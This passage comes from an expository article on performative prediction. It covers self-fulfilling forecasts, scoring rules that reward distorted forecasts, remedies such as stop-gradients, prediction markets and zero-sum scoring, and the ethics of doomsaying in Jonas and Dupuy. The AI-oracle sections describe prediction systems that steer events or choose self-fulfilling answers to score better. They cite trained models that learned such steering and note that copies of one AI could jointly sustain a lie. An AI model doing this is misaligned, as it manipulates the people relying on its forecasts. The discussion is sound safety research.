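Aubert also thought the proof was redundant, since experience had already shown that published election forecasts can come true. This argument is less convincing. A published forecast can come true because nobody reacted to it, or because the reaction happened to cancel an error in the original estimate. Neither case shows that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997), more than forty years after his first paper.

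Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. It may be reasonable to assume that the price in a single market responds smoothly to the forecast, but Jordan's result is a reason not to assume that a correct forecast exists in a more complicated system.

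### What the forecaster has to know

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to know how far people will believe her in order to find it, because the correct figure is different for every degree of belief. In the banking example, suppose that banks which only half believe a warning take half the precautions. The response function becomes R(a) = 0.4 − 0.25a, and the correct forecast rises:

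| How banks treat the announcement | Correct forecast | Actual risk if the forecaster announces 26.7% |
|---|---|---|
| They fully believe it | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| They half believe it | 32% | 33.3% |
| They ignore it | 40% | 40% |

A forecaster who overestimates her influence will therefore announce too low a risk, because she counts on precautions that nobody takes, and one who underestimates it will announce too high a risk. In the election example, a point or so of the vote is at stake, and the pollster can check the adjustment at the next election. A forecaster of a catastrophe has no earlier case to learn from about how people respond.

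In his 2023 model, Palacio-Vera assumes that forecasters do not know how much people will believe them. People act on their expectations of what others will do, then correct those expectations by some fraction of the error. Whether a public forecast can come true under these conditions depends on the mix of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same.

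In a simple case with hermits only, drivers choose between two equally good routes. If they expect a share Z of traffic on route A, a share 1 − Z takes it, so the correct forecast is 50%. A forecaster announces this, but drivers only partly believe her and expect 75%, so just 25% take the route. If drivers correct three-quarters of their error each day, their expectation moves from 75% to 37.5%, then to 56.3%, then to 46.9%, and settles at 50%. The forecast eventually comes true even though drivers doubted it at first. If they instead correct their whole error each day, their expectation alternates between 25% and 75%, and traffic never settles.

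With a mixture of hermits and trackers, traffic in such a model also settles at a level that doesn't depend on what people expected at the start. Palacio-Vera concludes that a public forecast can then be correct wherever a private one can. He adds demanding conditions for the private forecast, including that the system has only one stable resting point and reaches it before circumstances move that point. In 1964 the economist K. W. Rothschild found that a public forecast could even keep a market from settling. In his model of a farm market, prices swung less and less around their resting point if the published forecasts were perfect, but never reached it if the forecasts were flawed.

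Where everyone is a tracker, as in a bank run, expectations are self-fulfilling. No outcome is the natural one, so a forecaster has no basis for a private prediction, but any public forecast is correct if everybody fully believes it. Palacio-Vera argues that a correct public forecast becomes impossible once people believe it less than fully. In his example, a forecaster knows that the share of a group who cooperate will be half the share she announces. She announces seven-eighths, which turns out to be wrong because only seven-sixteenths cooperate, as she privately predicted.

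The example supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. If the group always cooperates at half the announced level, then R(a) = a/2, and a public forecast that nobody will cooperate is correct. The existence theorem still holds, but it may guarantee only a forecast that nobody would want to make.

Palacio-Vera acknowledges that his results depend on leaving out thresholds and on assuming that people learn from their errors in a particular way. They also depend on the situation repeating. Drivers who take the wrong route on Monday can take a better one on Tuesday, but people who underestimate the risk of a catastrophe may have no chance to correct themselves.

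### Randomised forecasts and calibration

Perdomo's 2025 theorem drops the assumption of continuity. The outcome can respond to the forecast in any way, including with sudden jumps, as long as it stays within fixed limits. But the forecaster has to choose some of her announcements at random, and the theorem guarantees their accuracy only on average.

In the threshold example, she could announce a figure just under 10% with a chance of 2/7, and 10% with a chance of 5/7. Her average announcement is then almost exactly 10%. Governments ignore the lower figure and act on the higher one, so the average risk is

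(2/7 × 30%) + (5/7 × 2%) = 10%

The average forecast and the average risk agree, and she can make the agreement as close as she likes by moving the lower figure closer to 10%.

This is weaker than calibration. The catastrophe happens 2% of the time when the forecaster says 10%, and 30% of the time when she says 9.99%. The two errors cancel only in the average over all her forecasts.

Perdomo's theorem asks for something between these two standards. A critic may check the forecasts with a set of tests, each of which gives more weight to some forecasts than to others. For example, one test might count only forecasts for coastal regions, and another might give more weight to high figures. The forecasts pass if, for every test c in the set,

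|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

Here p is the announced probability, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, x is what the forecaster knew about the case beforehand, E is the average and ε is a small permitted error. If the only test gives every forecast the same weight, the condition only requires the average forecast to match the average outcome. Adding tests makes the condition stricter. Perdomo calls forecasts that meet it "performatively multicalibrated".

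In the threshold example, the random forecasts pass every test whose weights change continuously with the announced figure. Such a test weights 9.99% and 10% almost equally, so the errors still cancel. The forecasts would fail a test that counted only figures below 10%, because the risk is 30% when those figures are announced. Perdomo's guarantee for forecasts of this kind therefore covers only tests with continuous weights.

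The forecaster doesn't need to know R in advance, because she can learn from experience. Perdomo's main illustration uses a method called K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. Before each forecast, the method scores every possible figure by adding up past errors, weighted by how similar those past cases and forecasts are to the present case and the figure being scored. A positive score means that similar forecasts have tended to be too low, and a negative score means that they have tended to be too high. The forecaster announces 100% if that figure has a positive score, 0% if that figure has a negative score, and otherwise a figure with a score of zero.

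After many rounds, the forecaster picks one round at random and uses the forecasting rule the method had reached at that point. Perdomo proves that the average error on each test shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

The intermediate value theorem applies here too. The scores vary continuously with the forecast figure, so if they are positive at 0% and negative at 100%, they must be zero somewhere in between. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had to assume that the public responds continuously, which a forecaster cannot control, whereas Perdomo only needs the scores to be continuous. The forecaster can choose how to calculate the scores.

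Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass these tests and still be very poor. In his example, the actual chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who announces 50% half the time and a slightly higher figure the other half passes every continuous test. But her forecasts are always close to 50%, so their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in that setting. Someone who always announced 0% would have an average squared error of only 0.01, because the event would then have a 1% chance of happening.

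Passing the tests can also lead to more deaths. In the threshold example, a forecaster who always announces 10% fails even the simplest test, since the risk is then 2%. But her average squared error is 0.026, compared with 0.09 for the forecaster who randomises. Governments also act every time she makes a forecast, whereas the forecaster who randomises leads them to do nothing on two occasions out of seven, which raises the average risk of catastrophe from 2% to 10%.

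A flood service that issues warnings for hundreds of rivers every year could at least observe the averages that Perdomo's theorem guarantees, but a forecaster of a single catastrophe makes only one announcement. If she randomly picks the figure just under 10%, the risk is 30%, and if she picks 10%, the risk is 2%. Her forecast is badly wrong either way, and the errors cancel only when averaged over both possible announcements.

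She could not learn the right mixture from experience either. With one round of data, Perdomo's bound for K29 allows an error of more than 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. Even on a single test, the bound requires about 25,000 rounds to guarantee with 95% confidence that the average error is below five points, and the catastrophe would have to be one the world could go through repeatedly.

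## Choosing among several correct forecasts

The proof that a correct public forecast exists does not rule out several of them. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that depositors will start a run on a certain bank before the end of the year. A figure below 10% worries few people. Between 10% and 60%, depositors start to watch one another, and every extra point in the newspaper adds 1.4 points to the actual risk. Above 60%, most of the people who might panic have already decided to, and a higher figure makes little difference. The response function has three pieces:

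- R(a) = 0.04 + 0.2a, for a up to 0.1
- R(a) = 0.06 + 1.4(a − 0.1), for a from 0.1 to 0.6
- R(a) = 0.76 + 0.2(a − 0.6), for a above 0.6

Solving R(a) = a on each piece gives correct forecasts of 5%, 20% and 80%. The newspaper could print any of these and be right about the same bank with the same depositors. The risk without a forecast doesn't determine which one to print. If that risk is 12%, printing 12% lowers it to 8.8%, so the estimate is no longer correct once it is published.

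Now suppose the newspaper prints a new figure every week, and each time it prints the risk that last week's figure produced.

| Week | Starting at 15% | Starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 13% | 27% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 33.7% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 39.2% |
| 6 | 5.1% | 46.9% |
| 7 | 5.0% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 72.7% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 78.5% |

The newspaper follows the same honest-looking procedure in both cases, but a ten-point difference in the first week determines whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

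The slope of R at a correct forecast a* shows whether weekly corrections lead towards it or away from it. Suppose the newspaper prints a* + e, where e is a small error. Close to a*, the graph of R is nearly a straight line with slope s, so the risk becomes about a* + s·e. The next figure therefore misses a* by about s·e, and the figure after n corrections misses it by about sⁿ·e. The miss shrinks if s is between −1 and 1 and grows if s is above 1 or below −1. If s is exactly 1 or −1, the slope alone doesn't show whether the miss shrinks or grows.

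The response function has a slope of 0.2 at 5% and at 80%, so each correction there removes four-fifths of the miss. At 20% the slope is 1.4, and a miss of 5 points grows to 7 and then 9.8. The 20% forecast is correct, but it is a tipping point, and the newspaper can hold the risk there only by printing exactly 20% every week. A continuous response function always has a tipping point between two correct forecasts that corrections lead toward.

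Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues use a smooth curve of the same shape in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts the probability of a bank run, and the correct forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The curve's slopes at those points are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so 60% is the tipping point.

### Stability and optimality

To compare forecasts that are all correct, a forecaster needs some other standard, and an obvious one is the score she can expect. If she announces a, her expected squared error is

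L(a) = (R(a) − a)² + R(a)(1 − R(a))

The first term measures how far the announced risk is from the actual risk. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the risk is 50%. For an event that forecasts cannot affect, the second term is fixed, so the forecaster can improve her score only by being more accurate. A forecaster whose public forecast affects the event can also improve her score by making the event easier to predict.

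Machine learning researchers distinguish two standards, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out. A forecast is "performatively stable" if no other figure would have scored better against the risk that the forecast produced. It is "performatively optimal" if no other figure would score better when each is scored against the risk that publishing it would produce. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, where only the true probability gets the best expected score, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the correct ones.

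The word "stable" is slightly misleading here, because the 20% forecast in the bank example is performatively stable even though weekly corrections move away from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare performatively stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data such a prediction generates never give the forecaster a reason to change it.

Calibration also fails to distinguish among correct forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes a failure probability for each of hundreds of similar banks, and announcing a probability a makes a bank's actual risk R(a) = 0.5 + 1.4(a − 0.5), limited to between 1% and 99%. The correct forecasts are 1%, 50% and 99%. If she announces 50% for every bank, half of them fail and her calibration is perfect, but her expected squared error is 0.25, which is higher than for any other announcement.

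*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes cases where methods that search for stable predictions settle on the one with the largest error. In 2025, Perdomo proved that forecasts of yes-or-no events that pass a suitable set of his calibration tests are also performatively stable. Stable forecasts can therefore score as badly as those in his example from the previous section.

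If the forecaster announces 1% for every bank, her expected squared error falls to 0.0099. The error is the same if she announces 99% for every bank, but then nearly all of them fail. Both policies are perfectly calibrated and performatively optimal, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would have no reason to prefer the one under which nearly all the banks survive.

### How scoring distorts a forecast

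In that example the best-scoring forecasts are at least correct. This is unusual. Take a bank with R(a) = 0.2 + 0.5a, for which the only correct forecast is 40%. Putting R into the formula for the expected squared error gives

L(a) = 0.2 + 0.1a

Her expected error rises with every point she adds to the announcement, so she minimizes it by announcing 0%, even though the bank then has a 20% chance of failing. Her expected error is then 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast.

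Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between "learning" and "steering" explains why changing the forecast from 40% to 0% reduces the expected error. If the risk stayed at 40%, the change would raise the expected error from 0.24 to 0.40, so it is worse as learning. But announcing 0% also steers the risk down to 20%, which lowers the expected error to 0.20.

The distortion can also go towards alarm. In the banking crisis of the previous section, where warnings lead banks to take precautions, R(a) = 0.4 − 0.5a for announcements up to 80%, and the correct forecast is about 26.7%. The expected squared error is now

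L(a) = 0.4 − 1.3a + 2a²

The slope of the expected error is −1.3 + 4a, which is zero at a = 0.325. The best-scoring announcement is therefore 32.5%, and the risk after publication is 23.75%. The forecaster exaggerates because the extra alarm makes a crisis less likely, so the outcome is easier to predict. Her stated probability is a little less accurate, but her expected error falls from 0.196 to 0.189.

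A short calculation shows why examples like these are the normal case. At a correct forecast a*, the term (R(a) − a)² is zero, and a tiny change in the announcement leaves it almost unchanged. The other term changes at the rate R′(a*)(1 − 2a*), where R′(a*) is the slope of R at a*. So unless the slope is zero or the correct forecast is 50%, the forecaster can improve her expected score by moving her announcement slightly up or down. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth strictly proper scoring rules. If the response function is drawn at random from a sufficiently varied family, there is zero probability that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is also correct.

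The size of the distortion depends on the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues' bound for squared error implies that if changing the forecast by one point never moves the risk by more than k points, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most k times its distance from 50%. The 32.5% forecast reaches this limit, since k is one half, the distance is 17.5 points and the error is 8.75 points. If k is only a fiftieth, the error is at most one point, because no forecast is more than 50 points from 50%. The problem is serious for a central bank or a very widely used AI system, but negligible for most people who post a probability online.

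When a forecast strongly affects the risk, a slightly inaccurate forecast can lead to a very different outcome from a correct one. In another of their examples, the risk is 2.4% if the forecaster announces 0%, and it rises by 0.97 points for each point announced until it levels off at 80%. The only correct forecast is 80%. Announcing 0% gives the best expected squared-error score, although it is 2.4 points too low. Announcing 80% instead makes the disaster more than thirty times as likely.

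#### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small if its designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that any such rule must attach very different stakes to errors of the same size. In their example, a human expert could gain or lose millions of dollars for forecasts near two-thirds but only a few cents for forecasts near one-half. The rule also still favours either the lowest or the highest forecast when several are correct.

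With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small. This limit applies to catastrophe forecasts that distinguish, for example, between no disaster, a recoverable disaster and a permanent one. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random response functions, the forecasts with the best squared-error scores had an average error of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and actual probabilities.

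Alan Chan considered audits in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. If the forecaster in the example with R(a) = 0.2 + 0.5a also expects a fine equal to half the squared distance between her report and 40%, her best report rises from 0% to 30%. A fine ten times as large raises it to 39%, but no finite fine of this kind raises it to 40%. If she receives a flat fee instead of a score, her best report is 40%, because only the fine then depends on what she reports. However, the auditor must be able to recognise a false report, and Chan notes that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one.

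Forecasts of human extinction have an additional problem, since nobody can give or receive a score after extinction. A forecaster who is scored only if humanity survives gets her best score by announcing a 0% chance of extinction, whatever she believes.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Some AI researchers have proposed building powerful systems, called "oracles", that answer questions but never act. Abram Demski questioned how safe this is in a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (October 2019). Its characters argue over a prediction machine whose makers want only accurate predictions. Some worry that the machine will achieve accuracy by issuing self-fulfilling prophecies.

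Two days later John Maxwell replied, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, that such a machine need not have any special notion of itself. Its model of the world might include a thing called the Predict-O-Matic, just as it includes banks and weather, without the machine connecting that thing to its own calculation. It could not then choose a prediction for the effects of making it. By November Maxwell had published another post, "Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness".

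A system's incentive to steer events through its forecasts depends on how developers train it. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023) that a system trained on historical data has no such incentive, because its predictions cannot change the past. Much current training probably works this way. For example, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares strictly proper scoring rules as rewards for training language models to forecast. It treats the same report as best under all of them, which is right as long as the model's forecasts don't affect the events.

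*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways steering could still arise. A system might search over possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the systems that score best, and some of those could steer even if nobody designed them to. A system trained on historical data might behave differently in use, once it can tell that people are reacting to its answers. Selection by score is the hardest of these to dismiss, because it requires no self-awareness and applies equally to human pundits, who keep their audience if their predictions come true.

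*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor of this kind, called "Scientist AI", and acknowledges that the problem applies to it too. An AI that aimed at long-run accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Even an AI that just gave its best answer each time could in effect choose among several self-fulfilling predictions. As an extreme case, Hudson notes that dead people are much easier to predict than living ones, citing earlier work by Evan Hubinger and others.

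### When the correct forecast is not the safest

The banking crisis with R(a) = 0.4 − 0.5a shows how far apart correctness, a good score and safety can be.

| Announced risk | Actual risk | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.400 |
| 26.7% | 26.7% | 0.196 |
| 32.5% | 23.75% | 0.189 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.340 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.640 |

As in the river town, the safest announcement is far from accurate. Announcing 60% is wrong by fifty points but leaves a risk of only 10%, and announcing 80% removes the risk but has the worst score in the table. A forecaster might therefore exaggerate the danger deliberately to reduce it. Where fear causes the harm, false reassurance is safer. With R(a) = 0.2 + 0.5a, announcing 0% halves the risk that the correct forecast would produce.

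When there are several correct forecasts, the forecaster may be able to avoid this conflict. At the bank with correct forecasts of 5%, 20% and 80%, the newspaper can print 5%, which is true once printed and much safer than the other two. Choosing 5% because it is safer isn't deceptive, but it works only if people believe the figure.

Suppose depositors expected a 40% risk before the newspaper came out, and they give equal weight to their own expectation and the printed forecast of 5%. They act as if the risk were 22.5%, which is above the tipping point, and the actual risk becomes 23.5%, far higher than forecast. If depositors now start from an expectation of 23.5% and the newspaper prints 5% again, the risk falls to about 12%, and printing 5% a third time lowers it to 5.7%. But if the newspaper corrects its forecast to 23.5%, the risk rises to 24.9%, and further corrections of this kind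 push it towards 80%.

In this example, the bank survives if the newspaper sticks to its forecast of 5% and fails if the newspaper revises the figure to keep it accurate. A newspaper that expected this sequence of events would know that its first 5% was false when it printed it. It could honestly say instead that the risk would be 5% if everyone believed the figure, though depositors might find that less reassuring.

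### Removing the motive to steer

Some remedies keep the forecast public but stop the forecaster from gaining by its effects. In machine learning, a "stop-gradient" is an instruction to treat some quantity as fixed while adjusting a system to improve its score. Treutlein and Hudson show that if the fixed quantity is the risk that the forecast produces, the system can settle only on a correct forecast. The newspaper's weekly corrections work the same way, since each week it matches last week's risk and ignores the effect of the new figure. But even if the newspaper isn't trying to influence the outcome, it still ends at 5% or 80%, depending on where it starts. Treutlein and Hudson accept this limit and say that such a system would be safer if there is a single, safe correct forecast, or if most correct forecasts are safe.

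Prediction markets weaken a forecaster's motive to influence the event. In Treutlein and Hudson's simplified model, each trader is scored on the probability they submit, but the public sees only a weighted average. A trader with little weight has little effect on the event and scores best by being accurate. Suppose a public forecast of a makes the event's probability R(a) = 0.2 + 0.5a, and forecasts are scored by squared error. A single forecaster would announce 0%, while ten equal traders settle on an average of about 38.9% and a hundred on about 39.9%, close to the correct 40%.

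*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a predictor that answers with a set of values. This is meant to keep it from favoring one self-fulfilling answer over another, though its answer can still influence the outcome. For the bank, the simplest version would be to publish 5%, 20% and 80% together, which would be more candid than publishing only one of them. But depositors who read all three may react differently from depositors who read only one, so a forecaster has to work out the reaction to the whole set before she can call it correct.

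### Forecasts that depend on a decision

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends giving a separate probability for each decision people might make. Its example is a simplified Covid-19 epidemic that works like the threshold case in the previous section, with social distancing as the government's response. No single probability is correct in this example, but separate forecasts with and without distancing can be. Climate scientists already do something similar when they forecast temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

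A conditional forecast works if it affects the event only through the decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a forecaster knows only which things can influence which, and not how strongly, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed if and only if this condition holds. It holds fairly well for a flood whose only remedy is a barrier the government must decide whether to build. It fails for a conditional warning about a bank, because depositors can also react to the warning.

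Scoring can reward a false forecast even where the condition holds, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against the outcome. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that can be applied to a town council choosing between two flood plans. Plan A gives a 50% chance that the town stays dry, plan B gives 25%, and the council picks whichever plan its engineer rates higher. If she is honest, the council picks A and her expected squared error is 0.25. If she falsely rates A at 20%, it picks B, her forecast for B is exactly right, and her expected error falls to about 0.19. Her lie goes undetected because plan A is never tried, and the town has a 25% chance of staying dry instead of 50%.

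Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot solve this problem in general, and they offer two ways around it. The council can pay the engineer mainly for a good outcome and add a smaller bonus for accuracy. Suppose she earns one point if the town stays dry, plus a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − her squared error). She earns 0.65 points on average if she is honest and 0.41 if she lies about plan A. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between the plans, so the council has to know roughly the size of that difference. It also has to put a value on every outcome, which is difficult when some outcomes are catastrophic.

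Alternatively, the council can estimate how much of the score is due to the event's unpredictability and remove that part, so that the engineer gains nothing from making events predictable. For yes-or-no events, this estimate requires at least two outcomes under each option considered, so the council cannot use this method for a one-off catastrophe.

In another approach, from Yiling Chen and colleagues, the decision-maker chooses at random, giving every option at least a small chance, so that every conditional forecast might be tested. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible option, even with a small probability. For example, a government could hardly promise to ignore one in a thousand credible warnings of catastrophe to keep its forecasters honest.

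### Making forecasters compete

Hudson instead has two or more forecasters make conditional forecasts and scores each by her accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If the council picks an option that is easy to predict, everyone's accuracy improves equally, so nobody's score changes.

With two engineers, the council could take the more favourable forecast for each flood plan and then choose the plan that looks better. Suppose both engineers rate A at 20%, when the true figure is 50%, and correctly rate B at 25%. The council picks B and the engineers tie. If one of them instead reports 50% for A, the council picks A and she beats her rival by 0.09 in expected squared error. An engineer also gains by correcting a shared exaggeration. If both rate B at 60%, the council picks B, and an engineer who switches to the true 25% wins by about 0.12 without changing the decision.

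Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, this scheme always leads the decision-maker to the best option in equilibrium, and the forecasts for that option are honest. An equilibrium here is a set of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only her own. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition gives such a guarantee, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

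He tested the idea by training small models in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models that were trained in the ordinary way and could influence the choice of action learned to steer it towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the full range of actions became less accurate, and the benefit to the user stopped growing. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the user's benefit kept rising, and the training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The experiment supports the theorem, but its setting does not resemble real policy decisions.

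The assumption that all forecasters know the same things is the weakest part of the argument when it is applied to real catastrophes. An engineer who understands plan B better than her rival might gain by steering the council towards it, where she is more likely to outscore the rival. Hudson's models did not do this when he made their predictions differ, but he leaves a proof for forecasters with different information to later work. The scheme also requires the forecasters to compete. If two copies of the same AI system tell the same lie, they both score zero, as they would if both told the truth, and the lie continues unless one of them stops telling it.

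## Prophecies of doom issued to prevent the doom

In the Bible, God orders the prophet Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. Jonah runs away at first but eventually delivers the message. The people fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares them. According to the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, as recounted in Shores's *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), Jonah ran away because he foresaw that announcing certain destruction would prevent it, and he did not want to be a false prophet.

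Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* quotes a retelling of the story of Noah by Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb. Tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a beloved child or his wife may wear. A crowd gathers to ask who has died. He says that many people have died and that they are standing in front of him. When they ask when it happened, he answers "Tomorrow". Nobody will be left to mourn after the flood, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark "so that it may become false", and later a roofer joins them.

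Anders's friend Hans Jonas stated the principle in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, his 1979 book on ethics and technology: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." He added that if the disaster did not happen, it would be unjust to mock the alarmists for having predicted it.

### Jonas and the worse prognosis

Jonas argued that people now have enough technological power to endanger humanity, and so have a duty to foresee the distant effects of their actions. Because those effects are uncertain, anyone who dislikes an alarming forecast can choose a milder one or dismiss them all. According to Gillouard (2020), in *L’éthique en temps de catastrophe*, Jonas responded by giving the bad prognosis absolute priority over the good one whenever one possible outcome would be apocalyptic for humanity. In his view, people may doubt the bad prognosis, but they must treat it as certain when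 they decide what to do.

The rule is easiest to defend when one mistake is reversible and the other is not, as when a society must decide whether to adopt a technology that might end humanity. If it rejects a technology that was in fact harmless, it loses the benefits but can change its mind later.

Jonas also saw that fear for people who don't exist yet rarely arises by itself. He thought people had to produce it deliberately, by imagining the harm until they felt remorse in advance. Gillouard objects that only someone who already accepts the duty to future generations will make the effort.

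The objection from false alarms is that Jonas's rule ignores how likely the disaster is. It requires the same response to a danger with one chance in a hundred as to a danger with one chance in a hundred million. Jonas limits the damage by applying the rule only to threats to humanity as a whole, so it doesn't require a town to evacuate whenever a flood is possible. But sometimes both acting and not acting could lead to an apocalypse. A system for deflecting asteroids could save humanity from an impact, but someone could also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth, so the rule forbids both building the system and not building it.

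This kind of worst-case reasoning also entered debates on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before the science is certain. Larrère, in *Le principe de précaution et ses critiques*, traces it to Jonas. Sunstein (2010), in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, argues that strong versions of the principle are incoherent because regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle bans the steps it requires. People choosing between two dangers have to compare how likely they are, which Jonas's rule was meant to make unnecessary.

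False alarms are worse where alarm itself raises the danger. The philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote in 1949 that people who are certain war is imminent help to bring it on by their certainty, while people who are certain of peace become careless and unintentionally help to bring on war. He thought that only people who see the danger and never forget it behave rationally.

Jaspers's remark implies a response function that is high at both ends and low in the middle. Suppose the risk of war is 50% if everyone is told that peace is certain, 50% if everyone is told that war is certain, and 10% if the announced chance is even:

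R(a) = 0.1 + 1.6(a − 0.5)²

The only correct forecast is about 22%, but the safest one to announce is 50%. A government that treats war as certain, as Jonas's rule seems to require, is in as much danger as one that has stopped worrying about it.

Whether treating the worst as true prevents a catastrophe also depends on what people do in response. In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy writes that in the nuclear age people must treat every alert from an early-warning system as though it were true, even if it is false. He means that they should do everything possible to prevent a war, but a commander who responds to a false alert by launching missiles starts one. This could happen, Dupuy explains, because nobody can tell whether an approaching ballistic missile carries a nuclear warhead until it lands. Russia therefore treats any such missile as a nuclear attack, and its official doctrine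 allows it to launch its own nuclear missiles before impact.

### Whether deliberate alarm is honest

In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* ("The paradoxes of the prophecy of doom", 2020), Dupuy describes the prophet's predicament. To be effective, the prophet has to publicly announce a future that he knows will not happen, because announcing it will prevent it.

Jonas's rule for decisions doesn't require scientists to deceive the public. A scientist can say that the chance of a disaster is 1% and that everyone should act as if it were 100%. She is then open about both her estimate and her values, and people can disagree with either. She deceives them only if she says the disaster is certain and expects them to take this as her real estimate.

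Lying about a risk so that people will act to prevent a disaster works only while they don't know about the policy, which weakens any defense of the lie by its results. Suppose the river town's engineers announce every spring that the levee has a 100% chance of failing, whether the actual risk is 5% or 60%. Once the residents notice, they can no longer tell from the announcement which springs are dangerous, so they can't save their effort for the bad years. The engineers have no stronger warning left for an emergency. The residents also lose the chance to decide for themselves how much work a given risk justifies.

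Anders's Noah is less deceptive than his words suggest. He stages a scene to make people imagine the flood, telling the living that they are already dead. None of them can take this literally, and the carpenter understands that he can still make it false. A government scientist who announces the same flood at a press conference can't rely on her audience to recognize her warning as a performance.

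### Dupuy's argument

Dupuy calls his proposal "enlightened doomsaying" (*catastrophisme éclairé*) and set it out in a 2002 book of that name. He agrees with Jonas that people should keep their eyes on the worst outcome, but thinks Jonas relied too much on fear. People can't fear a disaster that they don't believe will happen. His argument has five steps:

1. People often know that a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it.
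2. They do not believe it because they picture the future as a set of branches, on some of which the catastrophe never happens.
3. If they treated the future as fixed, they would believe in the catastrophe and act.
4. Anyone who announces a fixed future must choose one that still comes about after people have reacted to the announcement.
5. A catastrophe that people prevent fails this test, so the announced future must contain both the catastrophe and its avoidance.

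#### Knowing without believing

*Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, which Dupuy presented in 2005, takes its main example from the philosopher Henri Bergson. Before August 1914, war with Germany seemed to Bergson "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When it came, he was struck by how easily something so terrible had become real. Elsewhere Dupuy cites Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz. Levi quoted an old German saying that things that are not morally possible cannot exist.

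These examples show that people can have good evidence of a disaster and still not believe it. They are weaker evidence that disbelief explains inaction in general. A government may believe in climate change and still do little about it because its own voters would bear the costs now, while most of the benefits would go to people elsewhere or not yet born.

Another of Dupuy's examples seems to count against his remedy. He reports an English researcher's finding that communities recognise a risk to the extent that they think solutions exist. If that is right, a doomsayer could do more good by showing people a solution than by making the catastrophe look inevitable.

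Benoît Pelopidas raised a different difficulty in *De l’incrédulité à l’action* (2008), an article on Dupuy's philosophy. By Shores's account, he argues that people may need to live through a very severe catastrophe before they are wary enough of another, which is what they are trying to avoid. Dupuy hopes that imagining a catastrophe can take the place of living through one. Anders's parable illustrates this hope, but real neighbours might have ignored the warning.

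#### Branching time

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time "occurring time". In this picture, the future has many branches, and people's decisions help determine which one becomes real. Prevention makes sense here because, if a town strengthens its levee and the flood does no harm, it remains true that the town could have flooded. Someone who warned of the flood was describing a branch the town didn't take, so the warning did not have to come true.

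Dupuy objects that this picture of a branching future is too comforting, because as long as some branches avoid the catastrophe, people can tell themselves they are probably on one. In his 2023 introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, he writes that if a catastrophe is merely possible, its non-occurrence is "equally possible", and people then have too little motive to delay it.

However, two possible outcomes need not be equally probable. A forecaster who accepts branching time can still say that nineteen branches out of twenty end in disaster. Believing that the future branches also gives people a reason to act. The carpenter helps Noah because he thinks the ark will change what happens.

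Shores makes this point about people who face powerful opponents, such as climate activists opposing fossil fuel companies. The catastrophe may already seem nearly inevitable to them, and they may give up unless they think the outcome is still open. He develops an alternative from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, in which a present conflict pulls events towards several futures at once and well-placed disruption can weaken the stronger side's control. Like Dupuy, he does not measure how people respond. But his activists are at least a plausible exception to the claim that branching time makes people passive.

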